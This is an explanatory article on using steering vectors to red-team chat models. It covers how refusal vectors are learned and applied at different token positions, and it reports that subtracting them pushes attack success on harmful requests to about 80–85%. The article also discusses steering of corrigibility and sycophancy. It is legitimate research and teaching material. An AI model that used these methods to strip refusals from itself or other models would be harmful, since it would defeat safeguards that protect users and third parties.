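# Steering vectors in red-teaming language models: where the vector is applied during generation and what the results show

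## What is a steering vector, and what does it change in a chat model?

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. A harmless example comes from a 2023 experiment on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released that year. When asked whether it likes eating cereal, the model normally replies that it is an AI assistant and has no preferences or taste buds. When the experimenter subtracted a vector from its internal state, it replied that it loves cereal. Both runs used the same question and the same model weights, the billions of numbers that training had fixed.

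The vector came from comparing examples of declining to answer with examples of answering. Such a vector is called a refusal vector. Adding it makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to comply. The edit removed a trained disclaimer without changing the question or the model's weights, though one answer about breakfast proves little. Subtracting a refusal vector is one way for safety testers to find out how easily more serious refusals can be overcome.

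### From prompt to answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It passes these vectors through a series of layers, 32 of them in the smallest Llama 2. Each token has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself and is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer during a run. It may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

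Steering is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it. An experimenter who adds a vector halfway through the model therefore does what an ordinary layer does, and the later layers take the sum as their input.

Each layer has a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately, and attention, which moves information between tokens. A token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the current token's activation by a trained matrix to get a query, and multiplies each available token's activation by two other trained matrices to get that token's key and value. The head's output is a weighted average of the values, with each token's weight proportional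 to exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query, k is the token's key and d is the number of entries in each (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, *One Token Can Be Enough*). If only two tokens are available and this expression equals 3 for the first and 1 for the second, the output is three quarters of the first token's value plus one quarter of the second's. Because keys and values are both computed from activations, changing one token's activation can alter how heavily later tokens weight it and what they receive from it.

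A run has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and computes keys and values for every prompt token at every layer. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) describes the standard way to speed this up, which is to keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) explains that reading these stored copies saves the model from repeating the same computation at every step. The probabilities for the first token of the answer come from the residual stream of the last prompt token. This matters for refusals because the probability that the answer opens with an apology is already fixed by the end of prefill.

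The chat software, not the user, usually supplies that last prompt token. It wraps each message in a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Llama 2 Chat's template puts the question inside instruction tags, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses this format in its experiments. Some of the markers come between the request and the answer. These markers are the same whether the request is harmless or dangerous, but their activations can differ because attention at those positions can draw on everything the user wrote.

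### One addition, three choices

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the basic operation in one line:

h ← h + αv

Here h is an activation, v is the steering vector and α is the strength, which other papers call the coefficient, factor or multiplier. A negative α subtracts the vector. The vector is often a difference of means, which is the average activation on one set of examples minus the average on a contrasting set. Researchers then choose the layer, the strength and the token positions for applying v.

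The effect of a steering vector can depend heavily on the layer where it is added. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a vector for the topic of weddings and added it to GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, one layer at a time. Adding it at the first layer made wedding words more common. The effect grew at deeper layers, then declined. At the most effective layer, more than 90% of the steered texts discussed weddings, compared with about 2% of the unsteered ones.

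An experimenter can add the vector to prompt tokens only, to generated tokens only, or to both. These options are usually called prompt-only, response-only and full-sequence steering. The equation doesn't specify the token positions, so experiments that use the same equation can be quite different. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors at every position after the user's prompt, whereas Taimeskhanov and colleagues added theirs at every position of the prompt.

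Strength is harder to interpret than a single number suggests, because of normalisation. Before attention or the multilayer perceptron uses an activation, the model rescales a copy of it to a standard length. Take an activation with only three entries, h = (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Now add 5 times the vector (0, 0, 1). The sum is (3, 4, 5), with a length of √50, or about 7.07. Rescaled to length 5, it becomes roughly (2.12, 2.83, 3.54). The part that came from the original activation now has a length of about 3.54, which is 71% of its former size, although nobody subtracted anything from it. At a strength of 50 the original content would keep only about 10%. (Real models use learned scaling factors as well, and some first subtract the average entry, so the exact figures differ. The squeeze is the same.)

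The effect of a strength of 5 therefore depends on how long the activations are. If h had a length of 100 and the added vector were again at right angles to it, the same addition would leave 99.9% of the original. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of steering for grammatical tense and aspect, supports this. Llama-8B needed comparatively small strengths, which the study attributes to the length of its activations, and deeper layers needed greater strengths because the values there are larger. Raw strengths are therefore not comparable across models, or even across layers of one model.

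Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when every position receives the vector and the strength grows without limit, the model's output stops depending on the prompt and converges to what the normalised vector alone would produce. In their experiments, a very strong vector for joy made words such as "happiness" and "laughter" the most likely next tokens. They also show that, in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, average prediction error rises with the square of the strength near zero, so even weak steering raises the error slightly. Their experiments covered eleven real language models, and measurements on a million tokens of web text showed the same U-shaped curve around zero.

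Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a similar trade-off in two chat models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. As steering strength increased from zero, the tendency towards the target trait rose linearly and then levelled off. Coherent, on-task writing peaked near zero strength and declined in both directions. They propose that strong steering pushes activations outside the region familiar from training, and that the remaining layers can't decode them reliably there. The curves fit this explanation well, but they assume that this region exists.

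When a model stops refusing under strong steering, it may have lost something specific to refusal, or it may be too disrupted to produce its usual reply. Careful experiments therefore include a random-vector control, which repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal length to show how much of the effect comes from disruption alone.

### Refusal training, red-teaming and access

A chat model starts as a text predictor, which its developers then train to follow instructions and to decline some of them. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as training a separate reward model on human preferences between replies, then adjusting the chat model so that its replies score highly. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation don't use a separate reward model. For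 Llama 2 Chat, Meta asked annotators to write prompts that they expected to draw out unsafe replies, then choose the safest of several replies to each. Meta used those choices to train a reward model for safety, and used the prompts again during reinforcement learning.

This training changes how likely the model is to refuse, but it does not necessarily remove the ability to answer. That is why users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to write what it would normally refuse to write. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find such failures before someone with worse intentions does. Most red-teamers work by searching for prompts. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing, as judged by a stated grader (a person or another model).

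With steering, the tester pushes the model directly towards a compliant state instead of searching for an input that produces one. Testers hope that if a small internal push overcomes a refusal, some untried prompt would too. This hypothesis needs its own evidence, because a model can be in an internal state that no text would produce.

To add v to h, the tester must run code in the middle of the model's computation. This requires white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change the model's weights and activations. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone with suitable hardware has it to a model whose weights are public, like Llama 2. A customer who uses a closed model through a chat window can only send text. Insiders can therefore use steering as a diagnostic tool on a closed model, but an outsider could use it as an attack only on a model with public weights.

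Ostermann and colleagues distinguish the three ways of changing a model's behaviour by what each one modifies. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the change lasts until someone restores the old ones. Prompting changes only the input. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, and the change ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector.

A steering vector can add to the effect of a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, roughly the willingness to accept changes from its developers. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt, 0.83 with a steering vector, and 0.93 with both. The vector meant to increase sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, instead lowered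 that score from 0.63 to 0.60. These results come from a 2023 model, and answering multiple-choice questions is quite different from free conversation.

Steering is not generally stronger than prompting. The blog post *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) reviews results from AxBench, a benchmark that includes tasks such as making a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, and reports that steering methods lagged behind simple prompting. Steering is useful to red-teamers because refusal training taught the model to decline harmful requests in plain text, and a vector acts on the internal result of that training without requiring a better wording.

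The three methods are less distinct mathematically than in practice. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), prompting can be considered a form of activation steering that applies a different intervention at each token. Zhu and Zhu prove a narrower result for a single attention head. If the surrounding activations are held fixed and the head's matrices meet a certain condition, a suitable shift to one existing token exactly reproduces the output that an extra prompt token would have caused. They do not claim that a whole steered model is equivalent to a prompted one.

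Xu and colleagues connect steering to fine-tuning by showing that adding a constant vector is the same as changing a bias, the fixed term that a layer adds whatever its input. An experimenter who wants to steer every token at the same strength can therefore write the vector into the weights. But adding the vector while the model runs lets the experimenter steer only the user's request or only the answer.

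## How is a steering vector learned?

The most common method for finding a steering vector is the difference of means. Researchers average two sets of recorded activations and subtract one average from the other, which requires no training.

### Difference of means

Suppose activations had only two entries, and a researcher recorded four activations at the same layer. On a medical question, the activation is (2, 1) when the model refuses and (0, 1) when it complies. On a legal question, it is (4, 3) when the model refuses and (2, 3) when it complies. The refusing examples average (3, 2) and the complying examples average (1, 2). Subtracting the complying average from the refusing average gives the refusal vector, (2, 0).

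A single activation would not have been enough to show this, because the first entry depends on the topic as well as the behaviour. It is 2 both when the model refuses the medical question and when it answers the legal one. Moving from medicine to law adds (2, 2) whether or not the model refuses. Each set has one question on each topic, so the legal question raises both averages by (1, 1), which cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

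The topic difference cancels only when the sets are balanced. If the researcher had kept only the legal refusal and the medical answer, the difference would have been (4, 3) − (0, 1) = (4, 2). This is the refusal vector plus the full shift from medicine to law, so adding it would push the model towards legal topics as well as refusal.

Real activations have far more entries, and topic and behaviour rarely add up this neatly, so a vector taken from one pair of prompts also includes many differences unrelated to the behaviour. Turner and colleagues used a single pair for each vector, such as one prompt expressing love and one expressing hate. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over 408 pairs for refusal and 1,000 for sycophancy to reduce the noise from unrelated differences.

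### Contrastive activation addition

The method that Panickssery and colleagues built on these pairs is called contrastive activation addition. Each pair starts from one multiple-choice question with two options, one showing the behaviour and the other showing its opposite. A corrigibility question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and offers (A) yes and (B) no. The experimenter appends "A" to one copy of the text and "B" to the other, runs the model on both, and records the activation at the letter. In symbols, with N questions:

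v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, letter showing the behaviour) − a(question, letter showing the opposite)]

where a is the activation at the letter. The two texts are identical up to that point, so the difference has to come from the letter.

A single letter can carry something like refusal because attention at that position can draw on the options, and so on what the letter commits the model to. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting Llama 2 continue after each letter. The model typically went on to justify the chosen option, even when it would normally have disagreed with it.

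The answer letters also affect the activations, because "A" and "B" are different tokens. If the refusing option is A in half the questions and B in the other half, the letter's effect cancels, as the topic's did in the example above. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations, they could always separate them by letter. The activations also began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal this happened abruptly from one layer to the next.

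In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that vectors built with unbalanced lettering had mostly learned the letters rather than their meanings. They tested four chat models with questions about social norms. When they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. Under the original lettering, steering widened the gap between the target and its alternative by 4.63 on the paper's log-probability scale. After the reassignment, the vectors still pushed towards the old letters by 3.00 to 4.13, while the push towards the old meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

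The preference for the old letters nearly vanished when Gao and colleagues read the activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared. On a separate probability scale, it fell from 0.218 to 0.004. The problem isn't universal, since the vectors mainly followed the meaning on another dataset, which labels actions as bad, okay or good.

A vector that works on multiple-choice questions also may not affect ordinary replies. In Llama 2 7B Chat, subtracting the refusal vector of Panickssery and colleagues lowered the average probability of the refusing option from 0.74 to 0.42, and adding it raised the probability to 0.89. On open-ended questions, the refusal score hardly changed. On a scale of 0 to 10, it was 4.60 with the vector subtracted and 4.62 both without steering and with the vector added. Gao and colleagues retested the published vectors on two Llama 2 models and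 found that they clearly increased hallucination and sycophancy in open-ended answers, but found no clear increase in refusal (a change of −0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.18). Stronger steering can change open-ended answers, as the cereal example showed, but I wouldn't use a multiple-choice score to measure how well a refusal vector works.

Researchers still use the method. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) appends a complete positive or negative answer and reads the activation at the answer's position.

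### Before, during or after the answer

The subtraction is the same wherever the activations come from, but the position affects what the vector represents. At the answer letter, the model has just been committed to refusing or complying. At the last prompt tokens, it has processed the whole request but generated nothing, so the vector reflects what it is about to do. Averaging over response tokens mixes the decision to refuse with the other features of a typical refusal, such as apologies and tone.

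In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared different choices of text and tokens for learning a vector, using three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The target behaviours included mentioning a given subject, writing in a given style, talking nonsense and refusing. To get an emoji vector, for example, they could use a prompt that asks for emoji-heavy answers, the same prompt followed by such an answer, or the answer alone. They then took the model's activations at the last token or averaged them over all the tokens. They counted a steered reply as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

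Reading the last token of the prompt worked best, with an average success rate of 47.6%. Averaging over prompt and answer gave 42.6%. Averaging over the answer alone gave only 19.8%, even though the answer was full of the behaviour. (These are the best scores over a range of layers and strengths, so a researcher who had to fix both in advance would probably do worse.)

Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what a model is about to do from what it has already done. They tested the explanation on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the model has nothing left to work out once it has written "small" in reply to "big". Vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer. In an emoji-heavy answer, by contrast, the model is still preparing the next emoji while it writes, so an average over the answer also captures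 some of that preparation. When they removed the part of the prompt-and-answer vectors that matched this preparation, success on Gemma-2-9B fell from 52.1% to 30.5%.

I find the explanation plausible, but the ranking doesn't always hold. On Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over prompt and answer beat using the last prompt token, by 52.7% to 50.6%. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of a few persona traits came to a different conclusion. Their refusal test also measured whether a vector could make a model refuse ordinary questions, whereas red-teamers usually want to stop a model from refusing harmful ones.

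In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) computed a steering vector as the difference between the mean activations for 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. They read the activations at the chat-template tokens that follow the request, before the model had written anything. The requests didn't include answers, so nobody had to write an example of compliance with a harmful request.

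This contrast is less clean than the medical and legal example because harmful and harmless requests differ in subject, and the model normally refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones. We therefore can't tell from the subtraction alone whether the resulting vector represents the harmfulness of the request, the model's upcoming refusal, or a mixture of the two.

A better-matched comparison can remove more of the unwanted content from a steering vector. Ye and colleagues paired each prompt that set up a behaviour with a copy that dropped the instructions and examples but kept the final question and the opening words of the answer. Subtracting the copy's activation removed whatever came from the question and those opening words. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with averaged vectors succeeded 28.8% of the time with no subtraction, 60.1% after subtracting ordinary negative examples, and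 86.3% after subtracting the matched copies.

### Vectors found by optimisation

A difference of means measures how average activations differ between two sets of examples, without testing whether adding that difference changes what the model writes. Optimisation instead involves searching directly for a vector that makes the desired text more likely.

The researcher freezes the model's weights and starts with a random vector. The model receives a prompt and a target reply while the vector is active, and the researcher measures how probable the reply is. Gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the model itself, then adjusts the vector slightly to make the reply more probable. This repeats over many examples. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, give the usual next-token objective, which is to minimise

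L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁; h + αv)

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is the i-th token of the target reply, and h + αv is the steered activation. If the steered model gives the tokens of a two-token reply probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. If a better vector raises these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.92.

A preference objective uses two replies to each prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Training widens the gap between their log-probabilities, each divided by the reply's length so that long replies aren't penalised for having more tokens. A version called reference-free preference steering gives the reply that shows the behaviour extra weight when the unsteered model assigns it a much lower probability than the other reply. It also trains the same vector to suppress the behaviour, by making the reply without it the preferred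 one when the component along the vector is removed from the model's activations. *On representation steering* reports that suppressing a concept this way withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated a written instruction to avoid it.

Optimisation can also work with very little data. According to Bao and colleagues, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) used a single example to train vectors that control safety-relevant behaviour. This helps a red-teamer who has only one reply that shows the target behaviour. But the quirks of a single example can't be averaged out, so a vector could reduce the loss by favouring the particular wording of that reply. Only tests on other prompts can show whether the vector has a broader effect.

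Training a direction still leaves the question of strength. Researchers have usually fixed or sampled α during training and then searched for a good value for each finished vector, which can take hundreds of generated replies. Bao and colleagues train α and v together instead. This is harder than it sounds, because the model only sees their product, and a change in either one affects how much a change in the other matters:

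Δ(αv) = vΔα + αΔv + ΔαΔv

If the strength α rises from 4 to 5 while one entry of the vector rises from 0.25 to 0.30, their product rises from 1 to 1.5. Of that increase, 0.25 comes from the strength, 0.20 from the direction and 0.05 from the two changes together. Bao and colleagues want all three contributions to stay at a useful size as models get wider. They show that this requires the learning rates for strength and direction, which set the size of each training step, to be inversely proportional. The researcher still has to tune these settings, but only once for a given layer of a model instead of once for every vector.

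### Searching without target replies

Unsupervised search looks for steering vectors without choosing a behaviour in advance. One approach looks for a vector of fixed length that changes the activations in later layers as much as possible. The researcher then reads the steered replies to find out what the vector does. This might expose a behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, but a large internal change may not be interesting, so someone has to sort through the results.

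Researchers can take a steering vector from a trained sparse autoencoder, a separate network that has learned to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a collection of tens of thousands. They pick a feature that seems to match the behaviour, though Bao and colleagues point out that the collection may not contain the desired concept. Features chosen for their effect on the model's output steer better than features chosen for the text that activates them.

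### What AxBench measures, and why refusal may differ

AxBench, the benchmark in which simple prompting outdid steering, also compares these learning methods. The model has to work a concept into its answers to unrelated instructions, with 500 concepts for each of the two Gemma models below. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, an answer rated 0.5 for the concept and 2 for the others gets 1.0 instead of 1.5.

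Bao and colleagues tabulate these overall scores, partly from earlier AxBench papers:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained with the next-token objective | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Vector trained with the preference objective | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |

Both optimised vectors scored more than twice as high as the difference-of-means vector. The preference-trained vector beat prompting on the smaller model, but prompting was clearly ahead on the larger one. Carefully selected sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.546 on Gemma-2-9B.

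Optimisation alone doesn't guarantee a good vector. On the smaller model, a next-token vector trained at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.072, far below difference of means. The 0.663 in the table came from varying the strength during training and selecting the best strength for each vector. Training the strength together with the direction raised the score to 0.736.

I don't think the table shows that red-teamers should stop using difference of means, because mentioning a bridge in every answer is quite a different task from refusing or complying. A model asked for a cake recipe doesn't normally mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so the vector has to introduce the subject and keep it there while the model still explains how to bake the cake. Training has already taught the model to refuse some requests, so a refusal vector only has to change a choice the model already makes, often in the opening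 words of its reply.

Bao and colleagues observe that difference of means steers broad traits easily but specific content only with difficulty. Cheng and colleagues describe it as strong on refusal, citing earlier experiments in which it both induced and removed refusals. AxBench and the attack success rate also score replies differently. A clumsily written reply can lose points on AxBench and still count as a successful attack.

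Where the activations are read may also explain part of the gap. The AxBench version of difference of means uses activations from texts that already contain the concept, while Cheng and colleagues read theirs just before the reply begins. Ye and colleagues found that the method of combining activations mattered less once the activations were well chosen. With the matched copies subtracted, plain averaging succeeded 86.3% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 86.2% for a more elaborate method that extracts the main direction of variation among the differences. This evidence is indirect because neither method optimises the vector against the model's output.

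None of this proves that difference of means is the best way to learn a refusal vector. In 2024, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* reported that the literature gave no reason to prefer other ways of aggregating activations. The AxBench scores have since provided a good reason to try optimisation, but they don't show which method would find more failures in a refusal test.

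The choice of method affects which vector a tester gets. Cheng and colleagues learned refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B by all three methods, using the same layer within each model. The angles between the vectors for each model were about 65 to 84 degrees (cosine similarities of 0.42 to 0.10), although the vectors worked through largely the same connections inside the model. A model can therefore have several quite different refusal vectors, and its resistance to one doesn't show that it would resist the others.

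## Which tokens receive the vector, and does its effect carry over to later tokens?

In 2023, a reader asked Nina Panickssery (then publishing as Nina Rimsky) whether the activations she modified "stay in the residual stream" when the model moves on to the next token, and whether this matters. Panickssery replied that she added her vector at every position after the prompt. Because she had built it from a large set of contrasting examples, she saw little reason to expect it to work especially well at one particular token, and thought of it as making one kind of output more likely in general.

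The reply explains her choice of positions but not what happens to an earlier addition. When every new token gets the vector, the output can't show whether the additions to earlier tokens still have an effect. Finding out requires steering some tokens and not others.

### Steering only a few positions

In their GPT-2 XL experiments, Turner and colleagues added steering vectors to only some tokens of the user's prompt and to none of the continuation. To make the vectors, they ran two contrasting prompts, padded the shorter one so that both had the same number of tokens, and subtracted the activations position by position. A pair of four-token prompts therefore gave four vectors. They added the first vector at a chosen position in the user's prompt, usually the beginning, and the others at the positions that followed. They contrast this with a similar method for making answers more truthful,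 which adds the same vector at every position.

GPT-2 XL still went on to write about weddings, so the effect must have reached tokens that never received a vector. The vector's position also mattered. In one test, the team added a wedding vector at the front, middle or back of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and generated 100 continuations for each position. The continuations averaged 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words, respectively. The front and middle placements gave coherent text, but the back placement often made the sentence incoherent because words such as "party", "ceremony" and "dress" became the most likely to follow "said".

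The model predicts the first token of the continuation from the activation at the last prompt token, so a vector added there affects that prediction directly. A vector added at an earlier token can affect it only through attention.

### What the next token inherits

Suppose an experimenter steers a single token, A, by adding a vector after layer 10 of a 30-layer model, then switches steering off. The model generates the next token, B, and then processes it.

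B's residual stream starts from its embedding, a fixed vector for that token that contains nothing from A. In layers 1 to 10, B's attention reads A's stored keys and values, but the model computed these before the experimenter added the steering vector. So if the text is the same, B leaves layer 10 with exactly the activation it would have had without steering.

The difference begins at layer 11. *Moment-KV* (2026) explains that the model computes a token's key and value from its activation and appends them to the cache. From layer 11 upwards, token A's activation was already steered when the model computed its key and value, so the cached entries contain the change. Token B attends to those entries, which changes its own activation. B's keys and values in the layers above then carry some of the change to the next token.

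Each token has its own residual stream, so a modified activation does not carry over directly to later tokens. Steering affects a later token only through what attention copies from the steered tokens.

### Three routes

A steering vector can influence an answer in three ways. The most direct is through the current token, where the remaining layers turn the steered activation into probabilities for the next token. This direct effect ends once the model chooses that next token.

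The second way the vector's effect can carry over is through the cache, which keeps the steered token's keys and values available to every later token, including tokens that the experimenter doesn't steer.

The third way steering affects later tokens is through the text itself. If steering makes the model open its answer with "Sure" instead of "I'm sorry", the model generates every later token from a different opening. This effect remains even if a fresh copy of the model continues the text with no saved cache and steering switched off. A person typing "Sure" as the opening would have the same effect.

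An ordinary steered answer combines the vector's direct effect on the current token with the effects of the steered cache and the text already generated, so a high attack success rate can't show which of the three caused it. An experimenter can isolate the cache's effect by holding the text fixed and comparing the same later tokens with and without steered entries in the cache. Clearing the cache and letting an unsteered model continue from the steered opening isolates the effect of the text.

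### How much of what a token reads is steered?

The cache route has a simple formula if we ignore normalisation and assume that steering doesn't change the attention weights. Let wₛ be the weight that a later token gives to token s, let hₛ be that token's activation, and let W be the matrix that turns an activation into a value. If some of the tokens carry an extra αv, the attention head's output is

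Σ wₛWhₛ + αpWv

where p is the sum of the weights on the steered tokens. The first part is the output without steering. The second part is the steering vector's contribution, scaled by p. If a token gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens and only the first is steered, p is 0.5, and the head passes on half of what it would pass on if all three were steered.

Now take a prompt of 20 tokens and suppose that attention is uniform, so every available token gets the same weight. After 180 generated tokens, there are 200 tokens to attend to. Prompt-only steering has reached 20 of them, or 10%. Response-only steering has reached the other 180, or 90%, and full-sequence steering has reached them all. The shares change as the answer grows:

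| Generated tokens so far | Prompt-only | Response-only | Full-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 180 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 1,980 | 1% | 99% | 100% |

The first row is important for refusals because the first token of the answer often determines whether the model refuses or answers. Strict response-only steering can't change that token, because its probabilities are computed at the last prompt token. Steering can change it if the experimenter counts the chat-template tokens after the request as part of the response and steers those too. Two experimenters could therefore both describe their method as steering the response when only one of them can affect the first token.

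In practice, attention heads weight tokens unevenly. If a head gives each of the 20 prompt tokens nine times the weight of each generated token, prompt-only steering would still affect half of the head's total attention weight after 180 generated tokens, compared with a tenth under uniform attention.

The table also leaves out two effects. Response-only steering acts directly on the current token, while prompt-only steering stops doing so once the answer begins. Prompt-only steering still affects the generated tokens indirectly, because they attend to the steered prompt and some of the change carries over into their own keys and values. The 10% therefore counts only the tokens that received the vector and excludes those it affected indirectly.

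### When steering stops

The software can affect whether a vector added at an earlier token still influences later ones. Standard software uses a key-value cache, but simple experimental code may rerun the model on the whole text for every new token.

Suppose two programs, one with a cache and one without, add the vector to the newest token on each pass, from the start of the answer. With a cache, each generated token is steered when it is the newest, and its steered entries stay in the cache. After 180 tokens, steering has reached 90% of the 200 available tokens. Without a cache, each pass recomputes the earlier tokens without the vector and steers only the last one, which is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The first program therefore performs response-only steering, while the second steers a single token at a time. If both programs apply the vector to the same list of positions on every pass, they give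 the same result apart from rounding.

The same distinction determines what remains of the steering when an experimenter stops it partway through an answer. If the first 40 generated tokens received the vector and the next 140 didn't, 40 of the 200 tokens in the cache still have directly steered entries. If the program then recomputes everything without the vector, none do. The text of those 40 tokens stays the same in both cases.

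In the next turn of the conversation, the model's previous answer becomes part of the prompt. Suppose the model generates a 180-token answer with response-only steering, and the user then adds a 20-token follow-up. If the software has kept the cache, 180 of the 220 tokens in the conversation still have steered entries after steering stops. Rebuilding the cache from the written conversation removes those entries, but the model may still behave differently because the prompt now shows the assistant complying once.

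Steered entries can also build up over several turns. When Kang and colleagues (2026) edited the state at every token, the output became incoherent after a few turns. Vitenko (2026) cites their paper for this risk in *VERS*.

The layer also limits how much the vector can affect later tokens through the cache. In a 30-layer model, a vector added after layer 10 can change the stored keys and values in the remaining 20 layers, while one added after layer 29 can change them only in layer 30. A vector added after the last layer can't change any, because the model has already computed all of the token's keys and values. It shifts the probabilities for the next token and affects later tokens only through which token the model chooses.

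### Tracing a refusal vector through the model

Cheng and colleagues traced how the effect of refusal steering spreads after the layer where the vector is applied. They used full-sequence steering on three small chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen 3 8B with its reasoning mode switched off). On 100 harmful requests, subtracting the difference-of-means vector raised the attack success rate from 0–4% to 80–85%, as judged by LlamaGuard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe text. Adding the vector made the models refuse nearly all of a set of harmless requests.

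To find out which parts of a model produced this change, they treated the model as a network in which each connection runs from the output of one component, such as an attention block or a multilayer perceptron, to the input of a later one. They excluded everything below the steering layer, where the steered and unsteered activations are identical. That left 8,790 connections in Gemma, 124,441 in Llama and 195,865 in Qwen.

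They then adapted a technique called activation patching. The experimenter runs the model twice, inserts the signal on one connection from the first run into the second, and measures how far the prediction moves. The two runs usually have different prompts, but Cheng and colleagues used the same text in both and steered only one. They measured how far a connection moved the prediction from the unsteered model's choice of next token towards the steered model's, at each point in the answer where the two choices differed.

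The experimenters force the same text on both runs so that the vector can't affect later tokens by changing earlier words. Otherwise, a single different word early in the answer could change everything after it, and they couldn't tell the effect of the vector from the effect of the word.

Testing so many connections one at a time would take too long, so they estimated each effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to a small change. They averaged these over ten steps between the unsteered and the fully steered model. Next, they assembled the most important connections into a circuit, a subnetwork meant to explain the behaviour. They steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value, and scored the result as follows:

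faithfulness = (circuit − unsteered) / (fully steered − unsteered)

Each term is the model's preference for the steered token over the unsteered one. If that preference is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with only the circuit active, the circuit reproduces 8.5 points of the 10-point increase, so its faithfulness is 0.85.

Reaching Cheng and colleagues' threshold of 0.85 took about 900 connections in Gemma (10%), 13,500 in Llama (11%) and 16,100 in Qwen (8%). The connections outside the circuit had almost no effect on their own. Refusal steering therefore affects the output through a fairly small part of the network, even though every token receives the vector.

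A repeat of the analysis on Gemma and Llama used vectors trained on the next-token and preference objectives. These vectors point in quite different directions from the difference-of-means vector, but any two of the circuits shared at least about 90% of the smaller circuit's connections. A circuit found with the difference-of-means vector also recovered most of the effect of a trained vector, and vice versa, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%. All the vectors were applied at the same layer of each model, so these results don't show whether steering at a different layer would use the same connections.

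### Attention weights or attention values?

A steered token could affect later tokens by changing which tokens they attend to, through queries and keys, or what information they receive, through values. In all three models, the strongest connections led mostly to values, multilayer perceptrons and the final output step, and almost none led to queries or keys.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by blocking one effect at a time while the models generated full answers. To freeze the attention weights, they ran each step without steering and saved the weights, then ran it again with steering and substituted the saved ones. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution to the values or to the multilayer perceptrons, leaving in place whatever earlier steered components had changed. The attack success rates on the 100 harmful requests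 were:

| What the experimenters blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| All changes to attention weights | 74% | 70% | 70% |
| All changes to attention values | 6% | 25% | 33% |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 20% | 47% | 37% |
| The vector's direct effect on perceptrons | 57% | 9% | 50% |

Freezing the attention weights lowered steering performance by 8.83 percentage points, averaged over the three models and over both the harmful requests and the harmless ones that steering was meant to make the models refuse. Freezing the values lowered it by 64 points. Removing only the vector's direct effect on the values lowered it by 47 points, so most of the 64-point drop came from losing that direct effect rather than changes that had built up through earlier layers.

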